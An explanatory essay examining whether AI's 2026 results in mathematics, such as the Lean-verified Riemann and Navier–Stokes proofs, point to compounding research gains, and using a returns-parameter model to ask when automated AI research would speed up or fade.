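# Would advanced AI make compounding gains in mathematics and computer science, and would computer science be functionally solved?

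## What do the two claims say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and people disagree about two claims about what comes next. The first is that the gains would compound. AI would advance mathematics and computer science, those advances would improve AI, and the improved AI would advance both fields faster still. The second is that computer science would soon be "functionally solved". Any practically important question in the field that has an answer would get one quickly and cheaply on request, and people would have no practical problems left to solve.

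Neither claim implies the other. AI might stop improving at a level where it can answer every useful question in computer science, or it might keep improving itself for years while many of those questions remain open.

Both claims became more pressing on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had worked out the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* left open whether the ability behind the proof foreshadows faster progress in AI or does not reach far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

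### Proofs and experiments

A proof is a chain of steps from agreed starting points to a conclusion, each following logically from what came before. For example, Euclid's short proof shows that there are infinitely many primes without checking numbers one by one. If you multiply together any finite list of primes and add one, no prime on the list divides the result evenly, so the list must lack at least one prime.

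An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, one algorithm reads from the top and may need a million comparisons. Another checks the name in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats, which takes at most 20 comparisons. Mathematicians can also prove that no method based on comparing names can guarantee finding the name in fewer than 20. Such a result, which rules out any algorithm of a given kind that needs fewer steps, is called a lower bound.

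Computers can check proofs as well as carry out algorithms. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, and two independent groups of specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Lean is an example of a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether a proposed answer is correct. It doesn't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the real problem, so a person has to confirm that. Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?* compares this kind of automatic check to a spell-checker, which can confirm every word without telling you whether you wrote the essay you meant to write. A proof can also pass without anyone understanding its ideas. Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not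 yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported.

Researchers settle claims in formal fields, such as mathematics, by proof or calculation, and claims in empirical fields, such as chemistry, by observation or experiment. Computer science includes both kinds of work. LessWrong's *Computer Science*, a short reference entry on that forum, defines the field as the study of computers and algorithms "from both practical and theoretical standpoints".

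The most formal part of computer science is complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a problem requires, usually on an idealized computer. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Two of the computer scientists helping to organise an independent review discussed the result in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Ryan Williams of MIT thought the result, if confirmed, could make much more efficient computing possible in many settings. Russell Impagliazzo, who had co-proposed the hypothesis, expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his circle. These views are compatible, since a theorem can prove that a faster method exists for enormous inputs without making any program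 in use today run faster.

Other areas of computer science mix formal and empirical work. A proof shows that the halving search needs 20 comparisons, but only timing them shows how long they take on a particular machine. A programmer can prove that software meets a written specification, but not that the specification describes what the customer wanted. In security, a proof may show that breaking a cipher would require solving some very hard problem, but an intruder with a stolen password can get in without breaking the cipher. Machine learning, the branch that builds today's AI systems by fitting large models to data, is mostly empirical. Researchers who change a training method usually find out whether it helps by training a model and measuring its performance. Langley's 1988 paper on the field was already titled *Machine Learning As an Experimental Science*.

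### When one gain feeds the next

Returns compound when research results raise the rate at which later results are found. Suppose a group of researchers produces ten useful results in a year. If those ten help it produce fifteen the next year, and more than twenty-two the year after, its returns are compounding. If a new tool instead doubles its output to twenty a year and output stays there, the group has had a one-off speed-up. You can't tell the two patterns apart from one good year. Later results also tend to be harder to find, so a real feedback loop may still die away. Economists of AI express the balance between feedback and rising difficulty as a number called the returns parameter.

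The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for compounding gains in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". But his argument contains no quantities, so it doesn't rule out gains that shrink with each new machine until progress levels off.

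Yudkowsky (2013) addressed that gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He used a nuclear reactor as an illustration, and stated that he was not arguing by analogy. A reactor's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces through the fissions it causes. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below one. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how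 long each round takes as well as on the gain per round.

Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", ability grows only as the logarithm of the work that goes into it. A million units of work then yield about 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting those adds only about 0.00001 more. In a "combustion", AI speeds up a world economy that already grows by reinvesting its discoveries, but gradually enough for people to react. In an "explosion", an AI rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware, then repeats the process without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky defended a version of the explosion, but he presented the size of the returns as an open problem and asked each side to write down its curve of returns in a form that historical evidence could refute.

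### Three loops

Asking for the returns makes sense only for a particular loop, and talk of AI improving itself through research tends to run several together.

Results in mathematics make further results easier. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. AI systems can also train on checked proofs, because a reliable verdict on each attempt lets them learn by trial and error. This could go on for a long time and produce wonderful mathematics without making AI better at anything else.

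In a different loop, advances in mathematics make AI systems more efficient. Someone finds a faster way to do the arithmetic inside a model, or a better procedure for adjusting the model during training. The developer then needs less compute (computing power) for the same result, uses the saved compute to build a stronger model, and has that model look for the next improvement. This is the most literal version of the compounding claim, and it requires theorems that save money on computing in practice.

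In the widest loop, AI handles all of AI research, from choosing questions and designing experiments to writing the code and testing the outcome. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether progress would then accelerate on a fixed stock of computer chips, through better software alone. "Software" here covers nearly everything about an AI system except the hardware, including its architecture, its training data and the programs around the model. Progress would tend to speed up as AI researchers improved and slow down as easy improvements ran out. Forethought finds acceleration plausible but names two serious obstacles: limited compute restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months.

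The compounding claim is appealing partly because "progress in computer science" is ambiguous. Machine learning is part of computer science, so the phrase can include machine-learning experiments, and then it is almost true by definition that such progress improves AI. If the phrase means only theorems and provably better algorithms, whether such progress improves AI is an open question.

A famous proof bears most directly on compounding gains within mathematics. Yudkowsky drew a larger conclusion from the Riemann result in a comment that appears in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He argued that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. That may be right, but much depends on how much time and computation the test takes. Specialists checked 17 million lines of Lean within about a day, whereas testing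 an idea for training large models can require training one.

### Hilton's test

In 2025 Jacob Hilton, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), made a separate forecast for the formal fields in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He counted an AI as "vastly superhuman" at mathematics if, given a problem, it could return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours whenever a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years. Hilton considered this a serious possibility within four to eight years, even without help from AI that automates AI research.

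His main reason was that a computer can score every attempt at a mathematical problem with little computation. In other areas with this property, such as board games and video games, researchers have historically needed only modest effort to reach superhuman play. In four years, AI had also gone from struggling with grade-school problems to earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Going beyond human level would require problems and solutions that no human has supplied. Hilton thought two further ingredients were within reach: automatically generating varied problems in small steps of difficulty, and reliably translating ordinary mathematical language into a formal one.

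Most office work has no such scoring. Running a small business, for example, gives slow, ambiguous feedback, and Hilton expected that collecting it at scale could take several extra years. He also extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, which was then around 0.01% of world output. Even with OpenAI's optimistic projections, he estimated that it would reach only about 1% by 2033.

One reply to the post suggested that AI might learn to check informal proofs reliably, without a formal language, and that this skill would then spread to software engineering and other work that is fairly easy to check. Hilton agreed that this was possible in principle but doubted that machine learning would be robust enough without a formal check. Another reply objected to leaving out automated AI research, since an AI that was superhuman at every task that is easy to check could already do much of the coding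 that such research needs. If that is correct, the loops are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

The events of 2026 do not show that any system passes Hilton's test. The Riemann hypothesis had withstood far more than ten years of human effort, but Alpöge chose the approach, and his published timeline spans about six weeks. The test also requires success on any problem of the stated difficulty. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that when OpenAI presented the model's ten solutions, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said they had tried other major problems without success, though without spending much on each.

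### What would "functionally solved" mean?

Nobody in particular seems to have coined the phrase for computer science. The claim resembles several published ones but is stronger. In 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted that computers would take over the duller parts of mathematics during a short golden age, then become so good at proving theorems that pure research would change completely. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* states its forecast in the title. In L Rudolf L's scenario *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, published in 2025, code generation "looks solved" by 2026, apart from some wrinkles, and by about 2030 AI is incomprehensibly superhuman at mathematics and code. Even in that scenario, some tasks remain computationally intractable and AI research is still held up by expensive experiments. Others reject the vocabulary. A commentary in The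 Post, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, denied that AI had solved mathematics, because producing proofs "was never the whole job".

Computer science cannot be solved in the literal sense of having every question answered. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The busy beaver problem illustrates the difficulty. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a very simple computing machine with a given number of rules can run before halting. With one to four rules the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. With five the answer is 47,176,870, which a team made up mostly of amateurs established in 2024 after researchers had failed to do so for decades. With six, early searches suggest that the answer may be impossible to determine mathematically, according to Quanta Magazine's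 *The Year in Computer Science* (2024).

Such limits do not rule out every looser reading. The busy beaver problem has no direct applications, so engineers do not need it solved. Gwern, an essayist on AI, argues that theorems about computational difficulty hold only under conditions that people can often avoid in practice, for instance by using more resources or by solving problems more efficiently than their general class would suggest.

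One looser reading is that the systems people use are close to the best possible. The halving search has been proved to meet this standard. For most practical problems, no known lower bound matches the best known method, so nobody knows how much improvement is possible. This reading also conflates knowledge with its use, since a bank may run forty-year-old code long after an AI could have written something better.

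A more useful claim to debate is that every answerable question of practical importance gets answered on request. Anyone can test this claim by asking a question they would pay to have answered and timing the reply. The test extends Hilton's from mathematics to all of computer science.

How widely the test applies depends on the request. One reply to Hilton cited the Curry–Howard correspondence, a precise match between proofs and programs, and inferred that a superhuman mathematician would be a superhuman programmer almost by definition. That holds if the customer can state exactly what the program should do. Another reply expressed doubt that proofs are the main bottleneck even in mathematics, since knowing what is worth proving may be scarcer. An engineer might also ask which of two training methods will produce the better model. That question is important and has a definite answer, but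 there may be no quicker way to find it than to train both models.

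## How much mathematics has AI solved so far?

AI has come closer to answering hard questions on request in mathematics than in any other field. Most of the evidence dates from between May and November 2026, when AI systems produced solutions to several famous problems and hundreds of lesser-known ones. Some of these solutions have passed every check mathematicians know how to make, while others still depend largely on a company's claim that they are correct. Experts also did far more of the work in some cases than in others.

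### Before May 2026

AI models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but those problems had known answers. AI had a more modest record on open questions. Terence Tao of UCLA and three colleagues spent several months that year trying AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes short programs and repeatedly refines the best ones, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known answer to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought a specialist could have reached any one of the results in a few months. In February 2026, AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof within a week, with varying amounts of human help.

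Tao's group published its failures along with its successes, which was unusual. Tao described the wider record to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

Some of the reported solutions were not new either. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had only found existing solutions.

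### Points, maps and ten more problems

In 1946 Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives one pair fewer than the number of points, and a carefully scaled square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the grid. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements that do much better than the grid.

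OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so no expert had guided the work towards an answer. Other mathematicians quickly adapted the technique, which suggests that specialists could follow the argument and trusted it.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was settled on 19 July. It concerns polynomial formulas that send each point in a space to a point in the same space. The Jacobian determinant of such a formula measures how much it stretches or squeezes the space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the formula never sends two points that are close enough together to the same place. The conjecture was that it then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are, so you can always work back from the output to the input.

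Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, posted a counterexample he had found with Claude. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place. Few research results are so easy to check, since you only need to calculate one determinant and put three points into the formula. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said someone had already verified it in Lean by the time he woke the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, accepted that the counterexample was correct but wished it came with an explanation of why it exists.

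Buzzard also told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to cover gaps in an argument with plausible filler. Roytburg added that people would lose this advantage over AI once models could write proofs for a machine to check.

At the start of August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each as resolving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem, so not all ten are complete solutions. People used the model to write up its arguments as manuscripts, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean.

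The solutions cost little to find. In the announcement that Zvi quotes, OpenAI put the total at roughly $2,000, at the rates it charged for an existing model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) read the figure as up to $2,000 per problem, which would still put the cost of the ten results at $20,000 at most. But Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent such sums on without success, so nobody outside the company could work out the cost per problem attempted.

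### Navier–Stokes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven "Millennium Prize Problems". Mathematicians had solved only one of them when OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI agents had solved a second. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, for instance by running code and exchanging messages with other agents.)

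The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Engineers use them constantly, but nobody had established whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly must continue to do so. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out irregularities. The question is whether it always prevents the speed from becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's solution describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. The separate terms of the equations become enormous near the centre but cancel exactly, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*.

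The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that the flow always stays smooth. The other two say that it can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force to push on the fluid. OpenAI claims to have proved both breakdown statements. That would meet the terms of the problem, but it does not show that the flow can break down without an outside force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI.

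OpenAI's agents worked on a much larger scale than in August. About 100 agents first spent about 50 hours settling a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they reached a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. That is about 13 million tokens per agent.

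The agents worked out the mathematics, but people chose the problem and had a hint that it might be within reach. OpenAI stepped up its effort on 1 September after hearing that Alpöge and Buckmaster were working on something similar, according to NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*. The pair had actually solved a different problem, about fluids without viscosity under an outside force. Still, a rumour that experts are close is a reason to think that a line of attack may justify using a lot of computing power.

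Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the Lean check good reason for confidence and said the result would be the most important AI proof to date if it survived further scrutiny. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem only as "apparently" settled. In December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* cited a BBC report that people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes proof as confidently as the Riemann proof.

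### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, all from one unreleased model that had solved at least 372 long-standing problems within a few weeks (Hindustan Times, 2026). The problems spanned algebra, geometry, probability and logic. The average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. Understanding AI counts 706 results, which is closer to the number of manuscripts than to the number of problems.

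Two of the claims stood out. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of what Alpöge and Claude proved six weeks later. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. He also said that the proof relies heavily on ideas that people had "toyed with" but hadn't managed to combine. The other was a claim to have proved two versions of the Kakeya conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The conjecture is about how much space you need to turn a needle in many different directions.

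OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which it had not done in August. The agents solved about 9.3% of the roughly 4,000 problems posed. Only 127 solutions came with a machine-checked proof at release, which is 34% of the claimed solutions and 3.2% of the problems posed. If one in ten of the other 245 solutions turned out to be wrong, the success rate would fall only to about 8.7%. Errors in the unchecked papers are therefore unlikely to change the success rate much, although they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use a particular result.

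The failures matter more, but OpenAI has not said which problems they were. If a system had a 9.3% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and its attempts were independent, ten tries at every problem would solve about 62% of them. If a second system always solved one kind of problem, making up 9.3% of the list, and never solved the rest, ten tries would still solve only 9.3%. More computing power alone could take the first system much further, but the second would need new abilities. The published total is consistent with either case, and the real system is probably somewhere between them.

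The total also doesn't show how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. If its staff picked those that looked suitable for AI, the success rate on typical open problems would be lower. OpenAI hasn't said how often the agents produced convincing but false proofs that people or software then weeded out. Anyone who wants answers on request needs to know how often this happens, at least when the answers come without machine-checked proofs.

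Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, provides an outside comparison. The best system in its FrontierMath Erdős test solved 2 of 68 problems (2.9%) on a fixed budget. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.4% to just over 10%. The result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, particularly since the problems and budgets differed. In both cases, AI left at least nine out of ten problems unsolved.

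### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any given point. For the first million whole numbers, the formula gives about 78,628 primes and the true count is 78,498, a difference of about 130. Riemann linked this error to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these points, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. If this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of one million.

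Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis and had got only a partial result about the zeros. Alpöge says the successful attempt began on 6 October. By his account, he and Claude adapted an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on something like calculus, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge looked for a substitute in a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude proposed how long the chain should be, which was about a thousand links for a sum over a million terms.

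Alpöge guided the work to a promising starting point, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He judged that a full written version would be unreadable, so he released only the Lean files.

The result surprised people who followed the field closely. A month earlier, Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Understanding AI reported that a group of experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

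### Checking 17 million lines

The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, accepts or rejects each logical step. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations behind Lean and its shared library of mathematics, confirmed the proof in a joint statement on 21 November. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every file compiled, the kernel accepted every step, and the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

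The kernel itself could still have a bug, so Rubinstein also ran nanoda, a checker written independently by other programmers. It accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends. Andrew Sutherland of MIT used nanoda and two further checkers. One of them finished in just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The proof could be wrong only if several separate programs had bugs that let the same false argument through.

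The checkers still had to confirm that the final theorem was the one Riemann meant. That was easier than usual because mathematicians had settled on a formal statement before there was a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in the peer-reviewed paper *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to the Mathlib library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For a less famous problem, a company may have to write the formal statement itself, and someone else then has to confirm that it expresses the problem correctly.

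A Lean check also doesn't show why the theorem is true or which ideas in the proof are new. Progress on these questions has been quick but incomplete. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed six kernels in Rubinstein's check the next day. Alpöge had predicted that shorter arguments would soon follow.

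Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page version of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 statements in classical language, but it does not prove them and relies partly on the Lean files. A mathematician can read much of the argument in the guide, but not yet a complete proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute treats human understanding as part of a solution. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute accepts that Alpöge's proof has been "found and formally verified", but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It still refers to "claims" of a solution for Navier–Stokes. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute considers awarding a prize only after a solution has been suitably published, at least two years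 have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The Week reported that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the money.

### How much did people contribute?

The most famous result of the year was also one of the most heavily guided. Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, had studied every technique he thought might help, and recognized which old argument to imitate. The proof is good evidence of what a leading specialist and an AI system can do together, but weaker evidence of what would happen if someone without his training asked the same question.

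The October release is better evidence on that point because agents produced hundreds of solutions without an expert guiding each one, though people still chose the problems. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that attempts to get machines to pose their own questions had gone badly, with results that were boring, obviously true or obviously false.

Companies or their employees announced all of these results before any journal had reviewed them. As of December, no journal had published a complete, readable account of the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times. Peer review could add little confidence that the proof is correct, though reviewers could still judge how original it is and how it relates to earlier work. But someone still has to check the mathematics in the 245 October solutions that came without machine-checked proofs, and many of those papers run to more than 100 pages.

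Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, may have proved the Riemann hypothesis first. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University released Masullo's 900-page draft proof, which Masullo had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Understanding AI reported that those mathematicians are still working through it.

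## When do research gains compound, and when do they fade?

Whether gains compound depends on how much each round of research adds to research capacity and how much harder it makes the next round. When people do the research, the first effect is weak, since proving a theorem doesn't increase the number of mathematicians. But an AI researcher is software, so a discovery that halves the computation it needs lets the same chips run twice as many copies.

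In the Forethought report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

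Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so progress speeds up.

### A model with one number

To generalise the example, let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do on a fixed set of chips. Let R be all the research effort that has ever gone into improving it. The model assumes that

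S = R^r

or, in words, that S equals R raised to the power r. The exponent r is the returns parameter, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 2, twice the cumulative effort gives four times the efficiency.

The model also assumes that AI does all the research and that nobody adds any chips. Research effort then accumulates at a rate of cS per month, where c is a constant.

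These assumptions determine how growth changes over time. A 1% rise in R raises S by about r%, so the percentage growth rate of S is r times that of R. R grows at the rate cS/R, which means that S grows at the rate rcS/R. Since R equals S^(1/r), you can rewrite this as

growth rate of S = r × c × S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of S therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r), so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

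If r = 0.7, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.69, to double S, so each doubling takes about 2.69 times as much work as the one before. The workforce has doubled, so the work takes 2.69/2, or about 1.35, times as long. At r = 1, both the work and the workforce double, and the time stays the same. At r = 1.2, the work grows by a factor of about 1.78, and each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last.

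These ratios look similar, but their effects build up. If the first doubling takes one month, the model gives these times:

| r | Each doubling takes | 5 doublings (32 times as efficient) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 9.9 months | 4.5 years | 91 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
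| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 4.0 months | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The sum 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + … is about 9.2, so efficiency in the idealised model becomes infinite after roughly nine times the first doubling time.

The constant c has no effect on which row applies. If a company switches from a few hundred human researchers to the equivalent of a million, c jumps and every doubling takes less time, but the ratio between the length of one doubling and the next stays the same. A loop that fades can still begin with a burst of very fast progress. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and assumed for illustration that full automation would cut the doubling time for AI's research ability to one month. Even at r = 0.7,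 software would then improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Forethought considered this roughly comparable to the yearly progress of leading AI systems at the time, including gains from new hardware.

### Limits on growth

Efficiency can't grow forever, because a fixed set of chips can perform only so many operations a second. Some program must therefore make the best possible use of them. Once AI has found that program, further research achieves nothing and r is zero. Acceleration ends earlier, when r falls below 1.

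Nobody knows how far away this limit is. Forethought sees no reason to expect it to be just above human level, since humans are presumably the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. It also expects developers to train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which would leave plenty of room to make training more efficient. These are good reasons to think large improvements are possible, but they don't show that r would stay above 1 while AI was finding them.

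The distance to the limit matters as much as the exact value of r. If software could improve only a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, it would reach that limit in a little over six months with r = 1.2 and in ten months with r = 1. An explosion that stops after ten doublings is therefore hard to tell apart from steady exponential growth, but with r = 0.7 the same progress would take four and a half years.

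Some parts of an AI system may also reach their limits long before others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of the low-level code that carries out a model's arithmetic. If that code already achieves 50% of the best possible efficiency, it can improve only by a factor of two. They also consider a system with two necessary processes. Suppose each uses half of the total computation, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI cuts that one's computation to zero, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", which end unless AI also learns to improve the part that limits progress.

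### Estimating r

You can estimate r from human research, which also has an input (effort) and an output (efficiency). If both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, using an analysis from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months. *Estimating Idea Production* measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind today's AI. The central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

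The same group's estimates for other kinds of software vary widely:

- 0.8 for chess programs
- 1.1 for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of simple numerical constraints
- 1.6 for the amount of data an AI system needs in order to learn by trial and error
- 3.5 for satisfiability solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true

Forethought added a rougher estimate for algorithms in general. In a study of many families of algorithms, the median family became 28% more efficient per year on very large problems. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year over several decades. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, but Forethought warned readers to treat this figure with particular caution. Close to half of the families had barely improved.

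The highest values of r come from the more formal parts of computer science. They don't by themselves show that progress there compounds, because r measures only how much progress research produces in a field. A high r for satisfiability solvers produces compounding gains only if better solvers lead to more or better research on solvers. If language models do the research, a faster solver may help them with some tasks without making them any cheaper to run.

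Forethought then raised its estimates to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as giving models tools or training them further on particular skills. It thought these might double r, partly because Anthropic had informally estimated that they were worth about as much per year as better training algorithms. It allowed up to another doubling for entirely new abilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss. Its best guess was an r between about 1 and 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for the case relevant here, where the stock of chips stays fixed. That range includes both fading and explosive growth, and Forethought concluded only that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if nobody intervened.

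### What counts as research effort?

The weakest part of these estimates is the measure of effort. Counting authors gives a student with one paper the same weight as the leader of a major laboratory, and it misses any change in how able or hard-working the average researcher is. The count also depends on where you draw the boundary of the field. For chess programs, Erdil and colleagues point out that you could count only the people working on the best programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. A small group in a new field can grow much faster than the wider profession, and faster growth in effort lowers the estimate of r.

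The choice of how to measure research effort can determine whether we predict that progress will speed up or slow down. If efficiency doubles every nine months, an r of 1.4 corresponds to effort doubling about every 12.6 months, and progress would be expected to accelerate. If the number of researchers who drove that same improvement had instead doubled every six months, r would be only 0.67, and progress would be expected to slow.

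Headcounts also leave out computing power. AI researchers in the 2010s had more and more of it for experiments, and some of their progress must be due to that. Attributing all of that progress to the researchers overstates what extra thinking alone would have achieved. Forethought's lower range for fixed hardware roughly adjusts for this.

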